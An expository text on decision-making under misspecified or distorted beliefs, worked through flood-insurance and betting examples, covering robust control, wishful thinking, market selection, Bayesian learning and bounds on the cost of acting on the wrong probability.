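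Strzalecki suggests measuring the penalty with bets on two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. If a bet pays 100 on red, a risk-neutral person with a penalty of 50 would value it at 50 for the first urn and 28.3 for the second. For a risk-averse person, the evaluator uses the first value to find the curvature of the utility function and the second to find the penalty, λ. A penalty measured with urns may not apply to the river, because a person can trust one best guess more than another.

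Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, notes that the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate the sure-thing principle. Someone with multiplier preferences can make these choices if each state is a possible mix of black and yellow balls, with the draw as a lottery within that state, but not if the states are the three colours.

### When every model may be wrong

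The worst-case rule over a set of priors assumes that one of the probabilities in the set is right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a policymaker has several climate models, each with scientific reasons behind it, but knows that all of them are simplifications. The policymaker therefore also considers probabilities outside the set, with a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest model. If the distance is KL divergence, the value of an act is its lowest multiplier value across the models.

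Suppose the models put the probability of a flood between 0.03 and 0.12, and the penalty is again 50. Cover is worth 8.8 at 0.03 and 28.5 at 0.12, so the owner pays up to 28.5. An owner who was sure that one of the models was right would pay up to 12. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the probabilities outside the set as "statistical artifacts" that protect the owner against errors in the models, rather than further opinions about the world.

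Their axioms use two preference relations, as Gilboa and colleagues do, and connect them with the same Consistency and Caution. The main change is a weaker form of independence for the relation that covers choices the agent can defend. For example, an owner with the single model p = 0.10 would rather pay 15 than risk losing 100, but would rather risk losing 10 than pay 1.5. The second choice is the first at a tenth of the size, so C-independence would require the same answer to both. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that agents who satisfy C-independence follow the plain worst-case rule, which makes no allowance for errors in their models.

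At a price of 5, the owner could not prove either choice right using the range from 0.03 to 0.12. With a penalty of 50, insuring is better under every model because cover is worth at least 8.8. This result is harder to accept because the argument for it relies on the owner's own degree of distrust. A hydrologist who trusts the estimate of 0.03 could reasonably reject it.

The worst-case probability and the highest premium also depend on the distance measure. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss the *Gini index*, which averages squared differences instead of log ratios. With the single model p = 0.10 and a penalty of 50, this index gives a worst-case probability of 0.28 and a highest premium of 19. Two owners with the same best guess and penalty can therefore appear to have different beliefs because they measure distance differently.

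### Hoping for a dry year

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, reverse the sign. Their agent enjoys looking forward to good outcomes, and so chooses a belief q that makes the future look better. The cost of this belief is λD(q‖p), because it is harder to believe something that the evidence contradicts. The agent maximises

$$\sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s))-\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,p),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q(s)\propto p(s)\,e^{u(f(s))/\lambda}.$$

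For the uninsured owner with λ = 50, the probability of a flood falls from 0.10 to

$$\frac{0.10\,e^{-2}}{0.10\,e^{-2}+0.90}\approx 0.015.$$

Declining is then worth 50 ln 0.9135 ≈ −4.5, so this owner refuses the policy priced at 5. From the highest price the owner would pay, the evaluator might infer a belief of 0.045, which is neither the 0.10 the owner started from nor the 0.015 they end up with.

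Here the shifted probability is what the agent believes, so this owner's belief differs from p, while the cautious owner's may not. Not all economists read the cautious rule this way. Caplin and Leahy describe Hansen and Sargent's agents as pessimists who distort their beliefs. Caplin and Leahy also point out that a wishful thinker makes the same choices as someone with a different utility function and undistorted beliefs, so telling the two apart requires data on beliefs as well as choices.

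Wishful thinking can also explain procrastination. Suppose a repair costs 1 today. Waiting lowers the cost to 0.5 if the owner turns out to be free and raises it to 2 if they are busy, and the two are equally likely. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so the owner should do the repair now. With λ = 1, a wishful thinker who plans to wait believes they will be free with probability 0.82. They therefore expect waiting to cost 0.77 and put the repair off.

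There is evidence of shifts in both directions. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1968 study at a racetrack in which people who had just bet on a horse rated its chances higher than people still queuing to bet rated theirs. They also cite a survey in which two thirds of entrepreneurs expected their firm to do better than similar firms run by others. In the other direction, the kind of caution Hansen and Sargent describe helps to explain why shares have to offer much higher returns than safe bonds. Caplin and Leahy leave open which model fits which decisions.

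### Beliefs that follow what one owns

The wishful owner above foresees how declining will change their belief. In another group of models, the belief depends on what the agent already has. Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, gives the example of someone who prefers an electric car to a petrol one, then inherits shares in an oil company. Owning the shares makes them think strict environmental rules are less likely, so they now prefer the petrol car.

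Kovach compares an agent's preferences with and without an endowment f, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in both cases. His main axiom concerns two events, A and B, where f does at least as well in every state of A as in any state of B. If the agent finds a bet on A at least as good as a bet on B without the endowment, and the prize for A is no smaller, then the same must hold with it. The two assumptions together are equivalent to a belief of the form

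$$q_f(s)=\delta_f\big(u(f(s))\big)\,p(s),$$

where p is the agent's belief without an endowment and δ_f never gives a better outcome a smaller factor than a worse one. A further axiom requires that if two endowments pay the same in some states, the agent ranks bets on those states in the same way under both. The relative odds of any two states then depend only on what the endowment pays in those two states.

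The economist Guy Mayraz had already studied the exponential case in 2011. In his formula, the endowment multiplies the odds of one state against another by $e^{k[u(f(s))-u(f(s'))]}$. A positive k gives optimism and a negative k gives pessimism, whereas Kovach's main axiom allows only optimism. An uninsured owner believes a flood has probability 0.015 if k = 1/50 and 0.45 if k = −1/50. These are the same numbers as before, but now both are beliefs.

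How much the optimist values insurance depends on whether they already have it. An uninsured owner who puts the chance of a flood at 0.015 would pay at most 1.5 for full cover. If they were already fully covered, a flood would cost them nothing, so their belief would stay at 0.10 and they would want at least 10 to give the policy up. This gap between buying and selling prices arises only for things whose value is uncertain. Kovach cites experiments that found such a gap for lotteries but not for mugs.

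In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's 2005 model, an agent chooses a belief once, before making any decisions. The agent weighs the pleasure of optimism against the losses from the bad decisions it will cause, calculated with the objective probability p. The model has no penalty for distance from p itself. Suppose an owner cares equally about the loss they expect and the loss they actually suffer on average. If they believe that a flood is impossible, they decline the policy, expect to lose nothing and lose 10 on average, for a total of 10. If they buy at a price of 4, they expect to lose 4 and do lose 4, for a total of 8. They therefore choose a belief in a flood high enough to make them buy. At a price of 6, buying would total 12, so they convince themselves that no flood will come.

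This owner's belief depends on which options are available. Kovach notes that in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, adding an option can change the agent's choice between the others. In his own model it cannot, as long as the endowment stays the same.

### Choosing the more comfortable explanation

People may also shift their beliefs by changing how they explain the evidence. Suppose an owner finds water in the cellar. The probability of a flood this year is 0.30 if the water came up from the river and 0.05 if it came from a leaking pipe. An owner who finds both explanations equally good and averages them puts the probability at 0.175. Another owner adopts whichever explanation fits better. If the river fits slightly better, this owner puts the probability at 0.30, but a small bias towards good news can lead them to choose the pipe and put it at 0.05 instead.

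*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) applies distortions like Kovach's to both kinds of reasoner and tests the predictions in a laboratory. A computer secretly chose one of two carts, and then urn X or urn Y in that cart. Participants saw one ball from the chosen urn and reported how likely the urn was to be X. The carts held different mixes of balls, so what a colour indicated about the urn could depend on the cart. In one part of the experiment, participants earned the same amount whichever urn was chosen, and in the other they earned more if it was X.

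The higher payment raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among people who adopted the best-fitting explanation and 0.5 points among those who averaged across the explanations. More than 60 per cent of participants averaged, and about 17 per cent chose the best fit. The estimated share choosing the best fit rises to about a third if the groups are allowed to differ in how erratic their answers are, but the payment still has a larger effect on that group. Qiao also expected the best-fit group to shift more when the two explanations fitted almost equally well, but the result was not statistically significant.

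Other experiments have had mixed results on how common such shifts are. Qiao cites one from 2021 that varied payments and found no significant bias towards good news. Another, from 2024, found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. A flood is a loss, and the evidence about its likelihood is ambiguous, so an evaluator should take the possibility of wishful thinking seriously but cannot assume that a particular owner is doing it.

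### Observations that separate these agents

The table compares owners who would lose 100 in a flood. All start from p = 0.10 except the two with fixed beliefs. The ticket pays 100 if the river floods, and the evaluator offers it to owners whose houses are already fully covered. The table assumes that everyone reports honestly and does not distort known chances.

| Owner | Most they pay for full cover | Most they pay for the ticket | Most they pay to escape a known 0.10 chance of losing 100 | Stated probability when uninsured | Stated probability when covered and holding the ticket |
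|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts p, with λ = 50 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk-averse, utility −e^(−x/50) | 24.7 | 4.5 | 24.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fixed belief of 0.247 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 10 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| Fixed belief of 0.045 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker | 4.5 | 24.7 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Mayraz's optimist | 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Mayraz's pessimist | 45 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.015 |

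An evaluator who can run further tests has four more ways to tell such agents apart:

1. *Shrink the stakes.* For the owner who doubts p, the price of cover per unit of loss approaches 0.10. For a risk-neutral owner with a fixed belief or a fixed set of priors, it stays the same.
2. *Give out tickets at random.* If people who receive a ticket then state a higher probability of a flood than those who do not, owning the ticket has changed their belief. Comparing people who chose to buy tickets would not show this, because they may have bought them because they already expected a flood.
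3. *Withdraw the policy from sale.* In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, an owner who can no longer insure loses nothing by optimism and should become more optimistic. In Mayraz's model, an uninsured owner's belief should not change.
4. *Offer early news that the owner cannot act on.* According to Caplin and Leahy, wishful thinkers prefer to find out later, because uncertainty leaves them room to hope, while Hansen and Sargent's agents prefer to find out sooner.

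A prize used to elicit the owner's belief also gives the owner a stake in whether the flood happens, so the size of the prize affects the answer. For the owner who doubts p, the matching probability is 0.045 when the prize is 100 and 0.099 when it is 1.

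## Computing the cost of acting on the wrong probability

Once an evaluator knows p, the agent's belief q and the agent's utilities, the cost of a mismatch takes one subtraction. Write $f_q$ for the act that is best under q. Then

$$\text{cost}=\max_f V_p(f)-V_p(f_q).$$

For the owner who declines insurance, the cost is −5 − (−10) = 5. If an owner's belief changes with the stakes, q is the belief they held when they chose.

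### A limit on the cost

An evaluator may know roughly how far apart p and q are without knowing which acts the agent will face. The useful measure is then the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event:

$$\|p-q\|=\max_A |p(A)-q(A)|.$$

For the owner and the evaluator it is 0.08. Let R be the gap between the best and worst utility that any available act can give. Then the cost is never more than

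$$2R\,\|p-q\|.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Count a flood for q if the number is below 0.02, and a flood for p if it is below 0.10. The two counts disagree only when the number falls between 0.02 and 0.10, which has probability 0.08. For any p and q, some joint draw of this kind disagrees with probability exactly ‖p − q‖.
2. When the counts agree, an act gives the same utility in both. When they disagree, the utilities differ by at most R. So $V_p(f)$ and $V_q(f)$ differ by at most R‖p − q‖ for every act f.
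3. Let $f^*$ be the best act under p. Its value falls by at most R‖p − q‖ when we move from p to q. Under q, the agent's act $f_q$ is at least as good as $f^*$. Its value falls by at most R‖p − q‖ when we move back to p. The total loss is therefore at most 2R‖p − q‖.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same argument for agents that act repeatedly.

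In the flood problem R is 100, so the limit is 16, about three times the actual cost of 5. Only the value of declining depends on the probability, and it drops by 8, from −2 under q to −10 under p. The owner thought declining was better by 3, but under p it is worse by 8 − 3 = 5.

Some problems reach the limit. Suppose p = 0.58 and q = 0.50, and the owner can choose a ticket that pays 100 if the river floods or one that pays 100 if it does not. The tickets are worth the same under q, so the owner is indifferent and may take the second. Under p, the first ticket is worth 58 and the second is worth 42, so that choice costs 16, and no smaller limit would hold in general.

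### Mismatches that change no choice

A large mismatch costs nothing if the agent would have chosen the same act anyway. Here are five owners who can buy cover at a price of 5 when p = 0.10:

| Belief q | Choice | Cost | Total variation distance | D(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decline | 5 | 0.10 | Infinite |
| 0.02 | Decline | 5 | 0.08 | 0.084 |
| 0.04 | Decline | 5 | 0.06 | 0.034 |
| 0.06 | Insure | 0 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
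| 0.99 | Insure | 0 | 0.89 | 3.82 |

The owner who is almost certain of a flood has by far the largest finite mismatch but loses nothing. However, that owner would also buy the policy at a price of 90 and would then lose 80. An evaluator who expects the agent to face many decisions should therefore average the cost over them.

If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an owner with q = 0.02 chooses wrongly only at prices between 2 and 10, and the average cost is

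$$\frac{1}{100}\int_2^{10}(10-c)\,dc=50\,(0.10-0.02)^2=0.32.$$

For the owner with q = 0.99, the average is 39.6. The penalty for a false report under the quadratic scoring rule is twice these amounts, so the rule is a reasonable measure of a mismatch when the evaluator has no idea what price the agent will face. If most prices lie near 5, beliefs on the wrong side of 0.05 matter more than they do in this average.

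### Betting at even odds

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bookmaker doubles the money a bettor puts on the winning side. In each round the bettor divides all their wealth between heads and tails. To get the highest expected growth rate, meaning the average change in the logarithm of wealth, the bettor should put 0.6 of their wealth on heads and 0.4 on tails, matching each side's probability. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) calls this betting one's beliefs.

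| Belief in heads | Wealth multiplied by, if heads | Wealth multiplied by, if tails | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 ln 1.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.085 |

After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the accurate bettor has 7.5 times their starting wealth, while the other has about 1/4,700 of it. The difference in growth is

$$0.6\ln\frac{1.2}{1.6}+0.4\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}=D(p\,\|\,q)\approx 0.105.$$

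The bookmaker's odds cancel out, so the gap is the same at any odds. But whether the bettor's wealth shrinks depends on the odds. At even odds, a bettor who overestimates heads still makes money if their belief is below about 0.695.

KL divergence measures the loss here, even though it contains no utilities, because the bettor's utility is the logarithm of wealth and any change in belief changes how the bettor divides the money. A risk-neutral bettor would put everything on heads with either belief, so the mismatch would cost nothing.

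The choice of utility also affects who seems to be doing well. The average wealth of bettors who believe 0.8 grows by 12 per cent a round, compared with 4 per cent for accurate bettors, because a few lucky runs produce enormous fortunes. An evaluator should have some reason to think that a person cares about the logarithm of wealth before attributing a loss of 0.105 a round to them.

Under this rule, a bettor who believes tails has zero probability bets nothing on it and loses everything the first time it comes up, which matches the infinite divergence.

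### Which beliefs survive in a market

Economists have long argued that markets take money away from people with inaccurate beliefs. In the market that Easley and colleagues study, traders buy assets that each pay out in one state, and the price of an asset is the average of the traders' beliefs in that state, weighted by their wealth. If trader n has belief $q_n$ and trader m has belief $q_m$, and neither changes it, the logarithm of n's wealth relative to m's grows on average by

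$$D(p\,\|\,q_m)-D(p\,\|\,q_n)$$

per round. The trader with the smallest divergence from p eventually holds almost all the wealth.

That trader need not be right. Suppose p = 0.6 and the only two traders start with equal wealth and believe 0.55 and 0.70. Their divergences from p are 0.0051 and 0.0226, so the log of the first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows by an average of 0.0175 a round. After 400 rounds, the first trader will typically be over a thousand times richer. The price starts at 0.625 and ends near 0.55, which is further from 0.6, even though the less accurate trader has lost almost all influence on it.

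In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni showed that, among traders who choose how much to save and have the same discount factor, those who predict accurately become the richest and drive out those who do not. A *discount factor* measures patience. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit in the next period counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Blume and Easley proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that when markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade on every state, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

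Patience can make up for a wrong belief. A trader with logarithmic utility saves a share of wealth equal to their discount factor in each round. Suppose an accurate trader saves 90 per cent, while a trader who believes the probability is 0.70 saves 95 per cent. Relative to the accurate trader, the second trader gains ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054 in log wealth per round by saving more and loses an average of only 0.023 by betting badly, so the accurate trader's share of total wealth shrinks toward zero.

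These results also require the economy's total wealth to stay within fixed limits. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms that markets favour accurate beliefs, but finds that in a growing economy the trader who is effectively less risk-averse survives. Blume and Easley show that markets can fail altogether to favour accurate beliefs when they are incomplete. For example, a trader who overestimates an asset's return may therefore save more, and if nobody can bet directly on the disputed states, the extra saving may outweigh the error.

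An evaluator therefore cannot treat wealth as evidence of an accurate belief. Selection can also be slow. Suppose two traders bet all their wealth on floods every year, one believing the probability of a flood is 0.02 and the other believing the correct value, 0.10. The first would typically take about 27 years to fall behind by a factor of ten. Selection does not affect homeowners who never trade on floods, so they can keep a wrong belief indefinitely.

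### When learning removes the mismatch

So far the beliefs have been fixed. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition under which two people who update by Bayes's theorem come to agree. Let p and q now be probabilities over whole sequences of years, and let $h_t$ be the record up to year t. If every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under q, then with p-probability 1

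$$\sup_A |p(A\mid h_t)-q(A\mid h_t)|\to 0,$$

where A can be any event, including one about the entire future. The two opinions are then said to *merge*. Because this is the total variation distance, the limit on the cost of a decision with bounded utilities also shrinks to zero.

The condition can fail even when every finite record is possible under both the true probability p and the owner's belief q. Suppose the owner believes that floods occur independently each year with probability 0.02, while the true probability is 0.10. In an infinite record, the share of flood years will be 0.10 with probability 1 under p but with probability 0 under q. The condition therefore fails, and the owner's belief about next year stays at 0.02 however many years of data accumulate.

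It holds if the agent gives some positive weight w to p itself, which also limits the total cost of learning. After T rounds of betting their beliefs at even odds, a bettor has $2^T$ times their starting wealth multiplied by the probability they originally gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. If they gave weight w to p, that probability is at least w times the sequence's probability under p, so they can never fall behind a bettor who believes p by more than a factor of 1/w. With w = 0.01 the factor is 100, a loss of at most 4.6 in log wealth. The bettor who always believes 0.8 about the coin exceeds that loss after 44 rounds on average.

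A more open-minded bettor may spread their prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. This prior gives exactly 0.6 a probability of zero, so full merging fails, although the forecasts for the next toss still converge to 0.6. The total loss now keeps growing, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of rounds, so between round 1,000 and round 100,000 the bettor falls behind an accurate one by a further factor of about ten. Easley and colleagues show that such a learner disappears from a market that contains a Bayesian whose short list of candidates includes the truth. Blume and Easley find that, among Bayesians who allow for the truth, markets favour those with fewer parameters to learn.

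We can also work out the cost of giving the candidates the wrong weights. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, measure a learner's error as the expected KL divergence between the predictions of someone who knows the process and the predictions of the learner. This is the growth that a bettor loses. Suppose the evaluator's prior over the coin's bias is P and the agent's is Q. Write $P_T$ and $Q_T$ for the probabilities that these priors give to a record of T rounds. Averaged over P, the agent's total error exceeds that of a learner who starts from P by

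$$D(P_T\,\|\,Q_T)\le D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The inequality holds because seeing the tosses helps distinguish the two priors no more than learning the bias would. The extra error per round is therefore at most D(P‖Q)/T. If the evaluator thinks biases of 0.5 and 0.6 are equally likely, while the agent gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then D(P‖Q) is 0.51. Over 100 rounds, the wrong weights add at most 0.0051 per round. If the agent gives a bias of 0.6 no weight, D(P‖Q) is infinite and the inequality sets no limit.

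### When the truth is not among the candidates

A belief is *misspecified* if it gives no weight to the process that generates the data. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian with such a belief becomes certain of whichever candidate process has the smallest KL divergence from the true one.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.7. The divergences are

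$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.4)\approx 0.020\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(0.5\,\|\,0.7)\approx 0.087,$$

so each toss adds 0.067 on average to the log of the odds in favour of 0.4. Starting from even odds, an agent who sees 50 heads in 100 tosses gives odds of about 790 to 1 that the bias is 0.4. This is the same arithmetic as in the market with two traders, where shares of wealth take the place of the weights on the candidates.

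More data makes this agent more confident and, in this example, less accurate. Before the first toss, the agent's probability of heads was 0.55, the average of 0.4 and 0.7. A bettor with that belief would lose 0.005 a round at even odds. After learning, the same bettor would lose 0.020 a round. The agent will now pay up to 60 for a ticket that pays 100 on tails, although the ticket is worth 50.

The agent's confidence can also swing between the two candidates forever, as it does when the true bias is about 0.553, equally far from both. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, add that the closest candidate in this sense can still be badly wrong about the quantity a scientist wants to know. They think misspecification is the normal case in social science, where they have never seen a model that comes close to the complete truth. A Bayesian agent cannot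 discover the problem by updating alone, because its prior gives zero probability to the kind of data that would prevent the agent from finding the truth.

Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to compare the data with what the fitted model would produce. A coin with a bias of 0.4 gives 50 or more heads in 100 tosses less than 3 per cent of the time, and 200 or more in 400 tosses less than once in 10,000. The agent can therefore see that even the better candidate fits badly before knowing what to replace it with. Gelman and Shalizi's own model of American voting failed such a check. When they expanded it, they found that the voting gap between rich and poor people is larger in poor states than in rich ones.

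An automatic trader needs a rule for when to abandon its candidates. Easley and colleagues suggest running a *no-regret* algorithm alongside the Bayesian method and switching to it if the Bayesian method falls too far behind. The algorithm works without a list of candidates and guarantees that its average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed division of wealth in hindsight, shrinks to zero. When the truth is on the trader's list, the expected total shortfall stays below a constant, because the trader rarely switches by mistake. If the truth is not on the list, the shortfall per round still shrinks to zero, while a Bayesian who never switched would keep losing at a steady rate.

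### Errors that an agent's own choices hide

Unlike in the coin example, the evidence people see often depends on what they do. Suppose an owner rents a pump every winter for 3, believing that without it the cellar would flood with probability 0.20 and cause damage of 20, an expected loss of 4. The true probability is 0.05, so the expected loss is only 1, and renting the pump costs the owner 2 more than that every winter. Because the pump keeps the cellar dry whichever probability is right, the owner never sees evidence against the belief.

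Game theorists call a stable pattern of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each person does what is best given their beliefs, and their beliefs fit everything they observe. In Formenti's definition, a belief q is consistent with the true probability p, given an act a, if both assign the same probability to every observation the agent might make after choosing a. If agents can see their own payoffs, any consistent belief gives the correct average payoff for the chosen act, so $V_q(a)=V_p(a)$.

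This determines where the cost comes from. Let b be the best act under p. The agent chose a, so $V_q(a)\ge V_q(b)$, and therefore

$$\text{cost}=V_p(b)-V_q(a)\le V_p(b)-V_q(b).$$

The cost is at most the amount by which the agent underestimates the value of the act they don't take. The owner underestimates the value of a winter without the pump by 3 and loses 2. An evaluator who checked only the owner's forecasts about winters with the pump would find no errors.

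Formenti proves that any outcome that is self-confirming with richer feedback is also self-confirming with poorer feedback, and that only the correct belief is consistent when the agent sees everything. A gauge outside the cellar wall would let the owner learn the true probability without giving up the pump. Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues showed in 2015 that, when people see their payoffs, greater aversion to ambiguity makes more outcomes self-confirming, because only the untried acts look worse. Formenti gives a counterexample to this result for people who also fear that all their models are wrong.

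Misspecified beliefs and actions that affect the evidence can also occur together. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the agent's belief then concentrates on the candidates θ that minimize

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D(p_a\,\|\,q_a^\theta),$$

where σ(a) is the share of the time that the agent has chosen a, $p_a$ is the true distribution of results after a, and $q_a^\theta$ is the distribution that θ predicts.

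A farmer has two fields, each of which gives a good harvest with probability 0.5. The farmer considers two theories: in the first, the upper field succeeds with probability 0.7 and the lower with 0.5, and in the second these figures are reversed. Planting the upper field gives results that fit the second theory, so the farmer moves to the lower field. The results there fit the first theory, so the farmer moves back. In the long run the farmer spends half the time in each field and always expects a success rate of at least 0.6 from the one that looks better. If a neighbour offers a yearly rent worth 0.55 of a good harvest, the farmer refuses and loses an average of 0.05 of a good harvest a year. Unlike the owner with the pump, the farmer could find the error by comparing forecasts with harvests.

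The farmer's behaviour is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, every act the agent keeps using is best given the agent's belief, and the belief contains only the candidates closest to the evidence those acts produce. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) shows that if an agent looks only one period ahead, has two acts and faces no exact ties between candidates, the share of time spent on each act settles at such an equilibrium. With three acts, the shares may never settle.

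They also study an employer who pays such an agent according to results, and find that a slight misspecification can greatly reduce the employer's best possible revenue. This is consistent with the limit of 2R‖p − q‖, which applies to the agent's own utility. When an agent who is nearly indifferent between working and idling chooses wrongly, the employer can lose a lot even though the agent loses little.

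### Small errors over many steps

When each choice affects the next, small errors add up. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ). Its belief about the next observation is always within a total variation distance ε of the truth, and it plans perfectly given that belief.

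By the argument with random numbers, the agent's predicted history and the true one still agree after t steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The value of any plan is therefore wrong by at most the discounted sum of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Choosing the best-looking plan can cost twice that. Their Theorem 11 gives the limit as

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

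which for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 is 1.65 out of a possible 10.

This figure is slightly too low, because the last line of the proof drops a factor of 1 − ε. The correct sum is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}=\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}\approx 1.83.$$

With γ = 0, only one step matters. The corrected formula then gives 2ε, as it should for a single decision with R = 1, while the printed formula gives 0.

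The worst-case example that Tětek and colleagues construct confirms the correction. A dam gives a utility of 1 at every step until it breaks, and 0 from then on. One way of running it is safe, and the other breaks it with probability 0.02 at each step. The operator believes that either way breaks it with probability 0.01, an error of 0.01 in both cases. The operator is therefore indifferent and may choose the dangerous way. With γ = 0.9, this choice lowers expected discounted utility by 1.69, which is more than the printed limit but less than the corrected limit of 1.83.

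The loss rises steeply as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the dam's operator loses 67 out of a possible 100, although the error at each step is the same. The corrected limit is then just over 100, so it does not exclude any possible loss. To get a useful guarantee for a patient agent, an evaluator needs much smaller errors at each step, or evidence that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

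Tětek and colleagues also let their agents rewrite their own decision rules. This does not increase the possible loss from a wrong belief if the agent plans perfectly. But if its planning is slightly flawed, the possible loss at later steps can grow exponentially, because the agent may adopt a rule whose bad effects are so far in the future that it gives them almost no weight.

An agent's prior can lead it to act badly even if the prior rules out nothing a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI has such a *universal prior*, which gives every computable environment a positive weight, with more weight for those that a shorter program can describe. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that some languages make the agent behave terribly. In one of their constructions,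 the prior gives so much weight to environments that punish any departure from a fixed routine that the agent never departs from it.

Suppose a routine gives a utility of 0.5 at every step, and abandoning it would give 1 at every step. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.4 to this environment and 0.6 to one in which abandoning the routine gives 0 forever. The agent therefore expects an average of 0.4 per step from leaving, so it stays. The routine gives the same results in both environments, so the weights remain at 0.4 and 0.6. Under the true p, which the agent's designer or some other evaluator would have to supply, the agent loses half the utility it could have had, even though its prior satisfies Blackwell and Dubins's condition for the routine and its forecasts are correct at every step.

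## Judging one agent: whose probability to use

Whether the agent that never leaves its routine decides well depends on which probability the evaluator uses and what the evaluator wants to know. The same is true of an owner facing flood risk.

### Four verdicts on one choice

An evaluator can ask four questions about an owner's choice:

1. Did the choice fit the owner's belief? It did if no other act had a higher value under q.
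2. Did the belief fit the evidence? It did if the owner's information supported q.
3. Was the choice best under p?
4. Did it turn out well? It did if the owner ended up better off than the other act would have left them.

Suppose five owners can each buy a policy for 5 that fully covers a flood loss of 100, and p is 0.10. Ana, Ben, Carla and David have seen their street's flood record, which supports 0.10. Eva's street has the same record, but only the evaluator has seen it, so Eva's evidence supports the regional figure of 0.02. Carla meant to buy the policy but forgot.

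| Owner | Belief | Choice | River | Fitted the belief | Belief fitted the evidence | Best under p | Turned out well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.02 | Decline | Dry | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | 0.10 | Insure | Dry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | 0.10 | Decline | Dry | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| David | 0.99 | Insure | Flood | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eva | 0.02 | Decline | Flood | Yes | Yes | No | No |

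An evaluator who looked only at results would praise Ana and Carla and criticise Ben, although Ben is the only one of the three who chose sensibly. The remedy also depends on the verdict. Ana should look at the record again, Carla needs a reminder, and Eva needs access to the record. David needs correcting even though he did well, because he would also pay 90 for the policy.

Eva's choice fitted her belief, and her belief fitted her evidence. Her choice can fail under p only because p includes information she didn't have, so a failure shows that she lacked information, not that she reasoned badly.

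### Giving up the best result on purpose

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who should choose a treatment that she knows is not the best one. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, presents the case using the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's numbers. The doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows that one of two drugs, A and C, would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which.

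| Treatment | Possible results | Expected value on Jill's evidence | Value in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| None | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should give drug B. B is certain to be 10 worse than the best drug, while A would be either 0 or 150 worse, an average of 75. A would be better only if its probability of curing John were above 14/15, or about 0.93. A test that showed which drug cures him would raise the expected value from 40 to 50. The 10 that Jill gives up is therefore the value of the information she lacks, and she made no mistake in choosing B.

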